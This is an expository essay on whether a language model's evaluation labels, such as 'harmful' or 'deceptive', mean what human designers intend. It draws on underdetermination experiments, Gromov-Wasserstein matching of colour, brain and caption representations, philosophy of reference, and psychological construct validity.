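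With random scenes, the second round even introduced an error in one run, when the script accepted "red and triangle" as the meaning of "ZUMU". The script had used that meaning to predict correctly that the word would appear, as the rule required, but the scene showed a fast red triangle, so the correct meaning would have led to the same prediction.

### Traps, missing scenes and unreliable speakers

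Cordella and Cappelli then tested learners with examples that fit two meanings. They showed learners only the 24 scenes on which "red and fast" and "red and triangle" agree, and asked what "ZUMU" meant. A second test used 16 scenes in which the shapes were still whenever there was an odd number of them, so "TIN" could mean either "odd" or "still".

Two passive learners, which did not choose the scenes they saw, picked the decoy in 50 of 50 runs for each trap. One looked for the feature that most often accompanied the word. The other correctly applied the same elimination rule as the full procedure, but it ended with both the true meaning and the decoy on its list, and its fixed rule for breaking ties picked the decoy. A different tie-breaking rule might have picked the true meaning, though only by luck, so the 100% failure rate is partly an accident of the design.

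When the full procedure could construct scenes outside the trap, it eliminated the decoy in every run. It found the correct meaning of "ZUMU" in 28 of 50 runs and left the word unresolved in the other 22. For "TIN", it found the correct meaning in 39 runs and reported a set of meanings that included the correct one in the other 11.

The harshest version had no separating scenes, and the procedure never settled on a single meaning. In nine of the 50 runs it reported that "ZUMU" meant either "red and fast" or "red and triangle", and in the other 41 it left the word unresolved. It left "TIN" unresolved in all 50.

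A set of equivalent meanings is still a useful result. Someone who will only see those 24 scenes can use "ZUMU" without knowing which meaning is right, and someone who expects to see a fast red circle knows to ask about that case. Similarly, an evaluator whose test set contains no honest mistakes could report that "deceptive" means either D1 (the statement is false) or D2 (the system represents it as false).

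Cordella and Cappelli describe their work as a version of Quine's indeterminacy of translation, though they don't claim to capture all of it. They test underdetermination, and none of their scenes would rule out a meaning like "undetached rabbit part".

Elimination also works only if the true meaning is on the list. To see what happens when it isn't, Cordella and Cappelli added two words. "NUR" applies when there are more shapes than in the previous scene, and "GUMO" applies to odd numbers of triangles and even numbers of circles. The script eliminated every candidate for both words and left them unresolved in all 30 runs.

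They then gave a language model the record and had it suggest new rules, which the script checked against all past scenes and four new ones. The script solved 18% of the awkward words with suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72% with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted no wrong translations with either model. These percentages depend partly on the setup around the models. With an earlier prompt, Sonnet's success rate on "NUR" was 0% because the script cut off its answers before they reached the rules. Fixing this and other details raised the rate to about 90%.

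A learner who runs out of candidates can tell that the list was incomplete, but this happens only if the evidence contradicts every candidate on it. A designer might think of D1 and D2 but not D3 (the system makes the statement in order to produce a false belief). The annotators' labels could then match D2 in every case the designer tries, and the designer might never think to test a statement that is true but misleading.

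Errors by the speaker are more harmful, because one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true meaning. Cordella and Cappelli simulated a speaker that wrongly added or dropped each word with a fixed probability.

| Error rate per word | Correct words per run | Wrong words in all 50 runs | Unresolved words per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.72 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 2% | 3.54 | 0 | 2.46 |
| 5% | 2.38 | 4 | 3.54 |
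| 10% | 1.16 | 5 | 4.74 |

As they emphasize, the procedure mostly abstains instead of making mistakes. But at 10% noise it accepts so few translations that about one in 13 of those is wrong. They suggest replacing strict elimination with a score that a single odd answer can't reduce to zero.

The same success is unlikely with real labels. In the experiment, the learner can construct any scene, and everyone agrees on what each scene contains. Every category has a sharp boundary, so there is no equivalent of a slightly harmful answer, and no word has two ordinary senses. The speaker answers every question, never changes its usage and never tries to mislead. Cordella and Cappelli list most of these restrictions and suggest trying a deceptive speaker next.

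### Matching similarities without names

Sometimes we can't ask a speaker about specially chosen cases, or we share no vocabulary to ask in. *Gromov-Wasserstein matching* can still compare two sets of items, because it uses only the distances within each set and requires no prior information about which item in one set corresponds to which in the other.

Suppose a person rates how different three colors look, on a scale from 0 to 7. A model rates three colors on the same scale, but we know its colors only as X, Y and Z.

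| Person | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 6 | 5 | 0 |

| Model | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 2 | 0 |

There are six ways to pair the colors. For each one, we can compare the person's three distances with the model's, square the differences and add them up.

| Red, orange, blue paired with | Squared differences | Total |
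|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 36 + 9 + 1 | 46 |
| X, Z, Y | 16 + 9 + 1 | 26 |
| Y, X, Z | 36 + 0 + 16 | 52 |
| **Y, Z, X** | **1 + 0 + 1** | **2** |
| Z, X, Y | 16 + 4 + 16 | 36 |
| Z, Y, X | 1 + 4 + 1 | 6 |

The best pairing matches Y with red, Z with orange and X with blue. The second-best swaps red and orange but still matches X with blue. This is typical of the method, which is better at placing items near their correct match than at distinguishing between similar items.

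The general formula also allows partial matches. Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in the first set, and $D'_{kl}$ the distance between $k$ and $l$ in the second. The algorithm looks for a table of weights $\Gamma$, in which $\Gamma_{ik}$ is large if item $i$ probably corresponds to item $k$, that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 \,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Each term is the penalty for matching $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$ at the same time. The weights must be spread evenly over the items, so the algorithm can't match everything to one color.

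With three colors we can try every pairing, but 93 colors can be paired in more than $10^{144}$ ways. The algorithm therefore starts from a random guess and improves it step by step. It can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, so researchers run it hundreds of times and keep the solution with the lowest total. They bring back the names only after that, to count how many items the algorithm matched correctly.

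### From colors to brains and captions

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues applied this to 93 colors in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023). They averaged ratings of color pairs within two groups, 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the codes computers use to specify screen colors. For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colors in RGB, which mixes red, green and blue light, and in LAB, a standard scheme meant to approximate human vision.

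| Compared with people with typical color vision | Correlation of ratings | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would be right about 1.1% of the time. The correlation column relies on knowing which color is which, and on that measure LAB looks nearly as good as GPT-4. Without the names, the method matches GPT-4's colors correctly but not LAB's. So the method detects differences that a correlation misses, and GPT-4 can't have been simply reading distances off one of the two standard schemes.

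This result concerns only GPT-4's ratings. The prompt mentioned people describing colors and asked for a number, and GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text written by sighted people. Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the model's internal representation of color resembles ours.

In the bottom row of the table, the two groups of people matched on only 7.5% of colors. Yet a color-blind person who asks for red paint wants the same paint as everyone else. They may pick up the wrong tin, but they would accept the correction. So a difference in two groups' similarity structures is not enough to show that they use a word to refer to different things.

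In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried a much harder test, with 1,854 photographed objects and 27 vision networks. The human distances came from 4.7 million judgments in which people chose the odd one out of three objects. Some of the networks were trained to predict category names, some (CLIP models) were trained on images paired with text, and others (*self-supervised* models) were trained on images alone.

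When the researchers kept the solution with the lowest total, as the method requires, several CLIP models matched about 20% of objects correctly and one reached 26.2%. Some networks trained on category names reached about 10%. Most of the others, including every self-supervised network, did no better than chance (about 0.05%).

A low total did not reliably indicate a good match, so the researchers also picked the solution with the most correct matches from all 500 for each network. By this measure, most networks trained with names or text reached about 10%, and the best self-supervised network reached 1.46%. The researchers needed the names to pick these solutions, so the figures show that a better match existed, but someone without the names couldn't have found it.

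The contrast between the two kinds of training holds either way, and again an ordinary correlation doesn't show it. Networks trained on category names and most of the self-supervised ones both correlated with human judgments at about 0.4. But the odd-one-out task encourages people to think about what objects are as well as what they look like, and Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that this favors networks trained with language. They also couldn't separate the effect of language from differences in the networks' design and training images.

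In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) got better results by adding steps to the basic method. They used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They grouped each person's responses into clusters, matched the clusters by their similarities, and used the matches to estimate a rotation that maps one person's responses onto another's. They then refined the rotation. The photographs used for this were different for every person.

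They tested the rotations on 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method picked out a second person's response to the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Standard Gromov-Wasserstein matching, applied directly to the 515 responses, was right 46.5% of the time. A method allowed to learn from shared photographs would have been right about 88% of the time with the same data.

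This method also depends on its random starting point, but Marcos-Manchón and colleagues chose among solutions without looking at the answers. They produced ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and kept the most consistent ones. Rotating from person 1 to person 2 and then to person 3 should give the same result as rotating directly from person 1 to person 3. This check filters out random failures, although a set of wrong rotations could also be consistent.

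People's brains have a great deal in common to begin with, but *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026) used a similar approach to match image models with language models that had been trained separately, without any known image-caption pairs. The error measure was the share of candidates that lie closer to an item than its true partner does, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one. The average was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for the best earlier method. With 1,000 captions to choose from, about 154 would be closer to a typical image than its own caption. A CLIP model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs scores 0.0006.

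Such a match is good enough to connect pictures of animals with sentences about animals, but it would be far too coarse to tell whether a model's concept of "deceptive" is closer to D1 or D2, which differ only on particular kinds of statement.

Schnaus and colleagues found that a few known pairs help a lot. In one test, with up to 20 pairs, their method's error was at least 14 times lower than that of the strongest alternative. They also found that matching works better when the two models arrange their items more similarly, but the usual ways to measure this similarity require known pairs. They acknowledge that there is no reliable way yet to tell from unpaired data whether two sets of items can be matched at all. Someone who runs the algorithm without names will always get a pairing, but may not know whether it is correct.

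### What structure cannot settle

Even a perfect algorithm can't tell which match is right when a structure matches itself in more than one way. Suppose five reports run from completely honest to completely deceptive in equal steps. Reversing their order leaves the distances between them unchanged. A judge model that had the scale backwards, treating the most deceptive report as the most honest, would therefore match a human annotator perfectly.

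The mathematician Max Newman described another symmetrical case in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Four people, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each person knows the people on either side but has not met the person opposite. If a second group has the same structure, we can pair A with any of its four members and then B with either of that person's two acquaintances, which determines the other two pairs. There are therefore eight perfect matches. If we find out who corresponds to A, two matches remain, and if we also find out who corresponds to B, only one remains.

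The colors in the 2023 study can't have been this symmetrical, or the algorithm would have had no basis for choosing the right match over the others. But researchers can't assume the same of a new set of items, and the lowest total doesn't show how many other pairings would produce the same total.

Newman used the ring in a footnote. His main target was Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world, and nothing about the things and relations that have that structure. Newman defined two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of the first always correspond to related members of the second, and vice versa. A diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group, although dots and people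 are nothing alike.

Newman objected that knowing this much tells us almost nothing, because we can define a relation that gives any four things the same structure as the ring of acquaintances. For example, given a spoon, a river, the number nine and last Tuesday, we can define a relation that holds between the spoon and the river, the river and the number, the number and last Tuesday, and last Tuesday and the spoon, and between no other pairs. So if we know only that *some* relation gives a collection this structure, we know only that the collection has four members.

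The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman's conclusion that, on Russell's view, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning that we could find out only how many things there are. Some philosophers reply that only natural or causal relations should count, which would exclude the relation between the spoon and the river. This appeal to natural relations resembles Lewis's eligibility constraint and has the same drawback.

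The objection is right that *some* relation among any 93 items will reproduce the human distances exactly. This doesn't make the color study worthless, because Kawakita and colleagues fixed their relation in advance, as the model's rating on a 0-to-7 scale, and then checked whether it matched, rather than searching for one that would. The same procedure failed with LAB. Newman himself said that a claim about structure is informative if it concerns a definite relation specified beforehand. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models with brain responses, gives this answer to critics who cite Newman.

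The answer is right, but it works only if researchers fix the relation before they look for a match. A model has many layers, and there are many ways to measure distance within each. If a team tries hundreds of combinations and reports the best, its result is more open to Newman's objection that some relation can always be found to make two sets of the same size match.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, structural knowledge is only knowledge of how many things there are. On the second, we can know a great deal about how things are related but not which things they are. Matching concepts by a definite relation avoids the first problem but not the second. A researcher may learn that a model's item Y stands to its other items as red stands to other colors, without learning that Y refers to red.

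Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between a system's internal structure and the world shows what the system represents only if the match helps explain the system's success at a task. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are each active in a particular place, and the connections between these cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. On some accounts of how rats plan routes, they find a short way to a goal by using this internal map, and they succeed because it is accurate. Without evidence of this kind, Williams says, a match could be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with something else, such as patterns in the text that a language model learned from.

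### Same structure, different labels

Two annotators can have identical similarity structures and still disagree about a label. Suppose they rank the same ten answers from least to most harmful and agree exactly on the distances between them, but one calls the worst two "harmful" and the other calls the worst five that. Gromov-Wasserstein matching will pair every answer with itself, even though the annotators report harm rates of 20% and 50%. Asking both whether the fourth-worst answer is harmful would reveal the difference.

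The color-blind participants show the reverse, with different structures but mostly the same meanings. An evaluation score depends on which items get the label, so questions about separating cases are the more direct test.

Similarity matching is useful when such questions can't be asked or nobody knows what to ask. It doesn't require a list of candidate meanings, and a mismatch may reveal a distinction the designer hadn't considered. The tests can also be used together. A few known pairs can rule out mirror images and make a rough match much more precise. Cordella and Cappelli intend to use their procedure to check proposed matches between different models' internal representations, but they haven't yet reported doing so.

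## Whether a language model's words refer to what ours do

Nobody can check what a judge model means by "harmful" the way Cordella and Cappelli checked translations of their invented words. Suppose an evaluator wants to count answers that could help someone do damage, and the judge marks an answer that explains how to kill a frozen computer process as "harmful". The judge may have made a mistake about harm. Or it may use "harmful" for something else, such as text that mentions killing, in which case the label is correct by the judge's own standard. Or the word may mean nothing when a model writes it, and the label is neither right nor wrong until a person interprets it.

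Philosophers have defended versions of all three answers. They mostly discuss *semantic reference*, which is what a word itself refers to, and set aside *speaker's reference*, which is what the speaker has in mind. A model's words might therefore refer to something even if the model has nothing in mind.

### Words with a history

A language model can learn from text alone, and text alone doesn't determine what its words stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the model's words may still refer, since even people need surprisingly little in order to refer. In their main example, Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, what he writes is false, because his word "Peano" refers to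 Peano even though he has read only that one mistaken sentence about him.

Luke's message is false, so "Peano" in it must refer to Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. If the name referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would have said nothing. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

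The text a model learns from has the same history. If the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it belongs. They find the usual reasons for doubt unconvincing, but leave open whether a model can have even an unspoken intention to use words as others do.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), tries to close this gap while assuming that models have no intentions. Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Koch argues that this requirement exists to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that training achieves this by making a model use words as they are used in its training text.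 The model then only has to lack any intention to use the name differently, which follows from the assumption that it has no intentions.

Samuel Wheeler objects in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025) that training uses text only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what Kant meant makes no difference to the count. Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is at best a summary of public documents. He also concludes too much from the comparison with counting. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a fallacy to infer from a model's initial training, which rewarded prediction, that the model only predicts words.

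The more serious objection for evaluation labels is that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", as Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models*. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, but Baggio and Murphy think the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead only to concepts in people's minds. Adjectives are difficult too. If John and James chase each other, we can say that John chased James athletically but not skillfully, and that James chased John skillfully but not athletically, even though there is only one chase and it can't be both skillful and unskillful.

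"Harmful" is also an adjective, and there is no obvious object that it was first used to name. Koch extends the argument to words such as "money", which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples. This works only if the samples share an objective type, and harmful answers may not. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate. Doctors, lawyers and content moderators use "harmful" differently, and a judge model has learned from all of them.

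Koch notes that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user's message and inherit its reference for the rest of that chat. If this also works for labels, then when a model judge reads a designer's rubric, the judge's "harmful" refers to the same thing as that designer's.

Even so, a borrowed referent guarantees little about accuracy. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that the appeal to history can make reference look "too thin", as if it were only a line from the output back through the training data to an object. A word can keep that connection while its user applies it badly. In Putnam's example, a person who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech". The statement is false because "beech" still refers only to beeches when this person uses it. Likewise, a judge that flags the frozen-process answer is wrong about the answer but still refers to harm,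 and this could be so even if it were wrong about half the test set.

### Books, copiers and newly coined names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines *bibliotechnism*, the view that a model's text has meaning in the way that a library's books do. On this view, models pass on what people have written, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. An author's words have *basic* meaning, and copies of them have *derivative* meaning. For example, if a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make the copy.

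The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this by considering two simpler machines. The first picks single words at random from its training text and copies them. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing because the word order is an accident. The second machine starts from that sentence and swaps in another name. It might write "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original.

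Preserving grammar isn't enough in general, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that models preserve *intelligibility*. People can understand the training text according to the conventions of English, and training leads the model to produce more text that they can understand in the same way. When a judge writes "This answer is harmful", the sentence, like the one about Plato, gets its meaning from human writing and may be false.

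This account has difficulty explaining how a model can coin a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just made from keyboard characters, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a solution based on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Interpretationism doesn't require the system to be conscious. A model could then intend a new name to refer to something, much as a person does, but it would no longer be just a library.

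Evaluators face a similar problem when they ask a model to sort failures into its own categories and name them. If the model calls one category "soft refusal", the usual meanings of "soft" and "refusal" only hint at what the label covers. The evaluators have to learn its meaning from how the model applies it.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that models can inherit meaning from text. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models lack these, so their outputs mean nothing.

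Their defense of the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. Conventions narrow the choice, but the speaker's attitudes must determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. The speaker doesn't have to think about this consciously. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and it is enough that one of them explains why she spoke.

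For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye look at how models process text. A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't determine which kind the model means. They add that a network of the same design can learn from brain scans or protein data, and can't detect that its input is language.

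The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that later layers revise each token's vector using the surrounding text, so a model can represent "bat" differently in sentences about baseball and sentences about caves. This weakens the argument that nothing inside a model could separate the two senses, though it doesn't amount to an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider several replies to their argument:

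- **Models defer to the community.** They answer that a general intention to follow common usage wouldn't settle which sense of "bat" a speaker is using.
- **A name refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it.** They answer that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". If the main source is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.
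- **Some words, such as "and", get their meaning from their role in reasoning.** They answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and" without expressing any thought.
- **Models preserve the intelligibility of their training text.** They answer with English\*, an imaginary language that has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If all the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model trained on English\* would turn out identical to one trained on English, so it can't be sensitive to meaning.

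The English\* example is less damaging to the view that history fixes reference. The people on Putnam's two planets were also alike on the inside, yet their word "water" referred to different liquids.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn so much from model outputs, even if the outputs are meaningless, because readers supply an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, it is useful to assume that "bat" means the animal.

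On this view, "harmful" in a judge's output is like the beep of a smoke alarm. The alarm doesn't mean anything by it, but we can still check how often it beeps when there is smoke. An evaluator can read "harmful" as "could help someone do damage" and check how often the label is right on that reading. Flagging the frozen-process answer is still a failure, but only by the evaluator's standard. Baggio and Murphy worry that this leaves the truth of model text to competing interpreters. For labels, a published rubric reduces the problem by giving everyone the same interpretation.

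### What the designers intended

Wheeler agrees that ChatGPT has no intentions of its own, but thinks its designers' intentions are enough. When a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", that sentence can be true because people designed the thermostat to show the temperature.

A second example shows that the designers needn't have a particular referent in mind. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and a bank's computer sends a message there for "SAMUEL". The name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The shared purpose of the bank and its customers, together with the form on which that Samuel entered his name, determines which one. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's words can refer in the same way, because its designers set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers, and succeeded. On this account, human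 writing is still essential, and an exact duplicate of the model that arose by accident would not be saying anything true.

This explains how a judge could be wrong. A thermostat with a faulty sensor shows the wrong temperature rather than correctly showing some other quantity. Likewise, a judge built to detect dangerous answers makes an error when it flags the frozen-process answer.

But a judge model often has two sets of designers. Suppose the company that trained it wanted it to treat any discussion of weapons as harmful, while the evaluator's rubric exempts history lessons. If the judge flags an essay on medieval siege engines, it does what the company intended but not what the evaluator intended. The bank example suggests that the purpose of the particular system should determine what "harmful" means, which favors the evaluator. However, Wheeler's account also requires the design to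 succeed, so the evaluator's intention won't be enough to settle the meaning if the judge mostly ignores the rubric.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar contents

Even if a model's words mean something, they may not mean what ours do. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in one community are dying younger. The system might identify a cause that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any other human category. Its label for this cause would have *alien content*, which our language can't express. When a system prints familiar words, such as "Lucie is high risk", it still takes a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

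The way a model's words get their meaning could also be alien, even if the meanings themselves are ordinary. Philosophers use *metasemantics* for the facts that give words their meanings, such as speakers' intentions or the history of a name. Cappelen and Dever suggest that for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, these facts might include how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied training text, extracts and stores web pages.

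They argue only that such things are possible, and they don't accept every proposal. For example, the position of a pet rock's quartz crystals isn't enough to show that the rock is saying it's snowing, because it doesn't explain why the rock's message would be true when it snows and false when it doesn't.

A judge's "harmful" could differ from ours in a much more ordinary way, by meaning "likely to draw a complaint from a reviewer". Reviewers would complain about most dangerous answers and few safe ones, so the judge's labels would nearly match the designer's even though the word meant something different.

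Cappelen and Dever discuss what to do if an AI system lacks our concept of harm, so that we can't just tell it not to harm people. One option is *bridging*, in which we find a concept the system does have that is suitably related to ours, perhaps because it depends on facts about human flourishing. Another is *integration*, in which we learn the system's concept ourselves. We could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that makes the system's red light flash", but then we would learn nothing from the word that we couldn't learn from the light. We would need "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, and it is unclear what kind of contact with the system would make it do so.

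### Error or a different concept

A judge's labels alone can't show whether it is making errors or using a different concept. If it flags dangerous answers and also safe ones that mention killing, it may mean "harmful" and sometimes be wrong, or it may mean "harmful or mentions killing" and always be right.

Frogs that snap at flies and other dark specks raise the same problem. Millière and Buckner point out that if a frog's brain state represents whatever causes it, the frog never makes a mistake. To call any response an error, we need a standard independent of the frog's responses. For a judge's label, the standard might come from the word's history, the designers' purpose or the evaluator's interpretation.

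Even with a standard in place, sharing a concept and classifying alike are different things. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers could help someone do damage, which is what the designer means by "harmful". Two judges label all 1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "harmful" | Could help someone do damage | Likely to draw a complaint |
| Dangerous answers flagged | 60 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
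| Safe answers flagged | 140 of 900 | 3 of 900 |
| Reported harm rate | 20% | 10% |

The true rate is 10%. Judge A gets the score wrong even though it shares the designer's concept, so for these answers the evaluator should use Judge B, which has a different concept but gets the score right.

Now suppose the evaluator moves on to computer programs, 100 of which contain a security hole that a typical reviewer wouldn't notice. Judge B flags almost none of them, so it reports a harm rate close to zero when it should be 10%, even though it hasn't made a mistake about complaints. Judge A may do better or worse, depending on how well it understands code.

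An evaluation therefore needs a judge that applies the label to the same cases as the designer's definition does, including kinds of case that haven't come up yet. A shared referent doesn't guarantee this, as Judge A shows, and isn't strictly necessary for it. If complaints and danger went together in every possible case, Judge B's scores would always be right, just as the permuted reading of "deceptive" never changed a score. But if two concepts overlap only on the cases tested so far, a judge that has agreed with the definition may disagree with it on new cases.

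Whether a judge has made a factual error or is using a different concept also affects how to fix it. If it labels the earlier advice about aspirin and heavy drinking "harmless", the evaluator can mention the risk of bleeding and see whether the label changes. If it does, the definition of "harmful" can stay the same. If the judge's response acknowledges the risk but still labels the advice harmless because the writer meant well, the judge is using a different criterion, and the evaluator should rewrite the rubric. A model may change its answer just because someone challenged it, so the evaluator should check whether mentioning an irrelevant fact has the same effect.

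Researchers can sometimes look for the source of an error inside the model. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether its internal activations represent the subject as plural, then change them to represent it as singular. If the model now writes the correct verb, it had probably misrepresented the subject. This test relies on English grammar to determine whether the subject is singular. To run a similar test for "harmful", researchers would first have to settle which answers are harmful.

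## What makes a score a measure of a concept

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone evaluated language models. They can't observe anxiety directly and compare a test with it, so they need some other argument that the test measures anxiety. The main accounts of what that argument must show differ on what gives a word like "anxiety" its meaning.

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) The test may measure anxiety, but it may instead measure ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing more. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an established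 anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect this pattern from a test of anxiety, not a test of ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things we can observe. They call these laws a *nomological network*. They accept that nobody yet knows precisely what anxiety is, because nobody knows all the laws about it.

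This view applies a descriptive theory of reference to constructs. On such a theory, the name "Peano" refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about Peano. Similarly, on this view, "anxiety" refers to whatever fits the network. The idea works well in physics. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a room, though no single thermometer could measure both, because one theory connects the two measurements.

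In other cases, a network may contain too few laws to pick out a single concept. Suppose a designer's whole theory of deception is that it becomes more common when a model has something to gain and less common when the user can check the answer. Telling users what they want to hear might fit both laws, and so might several other things.

Cronbach and Meehl recognized this difficulty, saying that a sparse network leaves a construct's meaning "underdetermined". They proposed doing more research to add laws to the network until the rivals are ruled out, as ambition was. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, blames psychologists for rarely doing this work. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends the approach for language models on the different ground that a network gives "reasoning" a definite content without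 settling whether reasoning really exists inside a model.

This is good advice about evidence, but the theory behind it, that the laws give a word its meaning, awkwardly implies that two groups with different laws are talking about different things. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't.

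### The use of a score

In 1989, Samuel Messick shifted the emphasis from tests to how people use them by defining validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) describes validity on this account as a property of an inference rather than a test. The proposed interpretation determines what the construct means, and the evidence has to support that interpretation.

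Critics complain that Messick's approach obscures a simple question, whether a test measures what its name says, by combining it with every other question about the test's use. A score can justify an action without measuring the concept it is named after. But Messick's approach works well when one score is used for several purposes. For instance, OpenAI's coding deception rate is better evidence of how often users receive false reports than of how often the model lies.

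### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. By this definition, a deception score doesn't measure lying unless models score higher because they lie more, however well the score correlates with other tests.

Their account fits a realist theory of reference, such as Putnam's theory of "water". In such a theory, a word refers to something real whatever people believe about it. Psychologists could be wrong about the laws of intelligence and still be measuring intelligence, just as Luke could be wrong about Peano and still refer to him.

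But for a label like "harmful", perhaps no such attribute exists. A model's tendency to give bomb-making instructions may be unrelated to its tendency to write slurs or bad medical advice. A realist can reply that a harm score is then an *index*, like a measure of social status that adds up income, education and neighborhood. People construct an index, so they should ask whether its ingredients suit their purpose.

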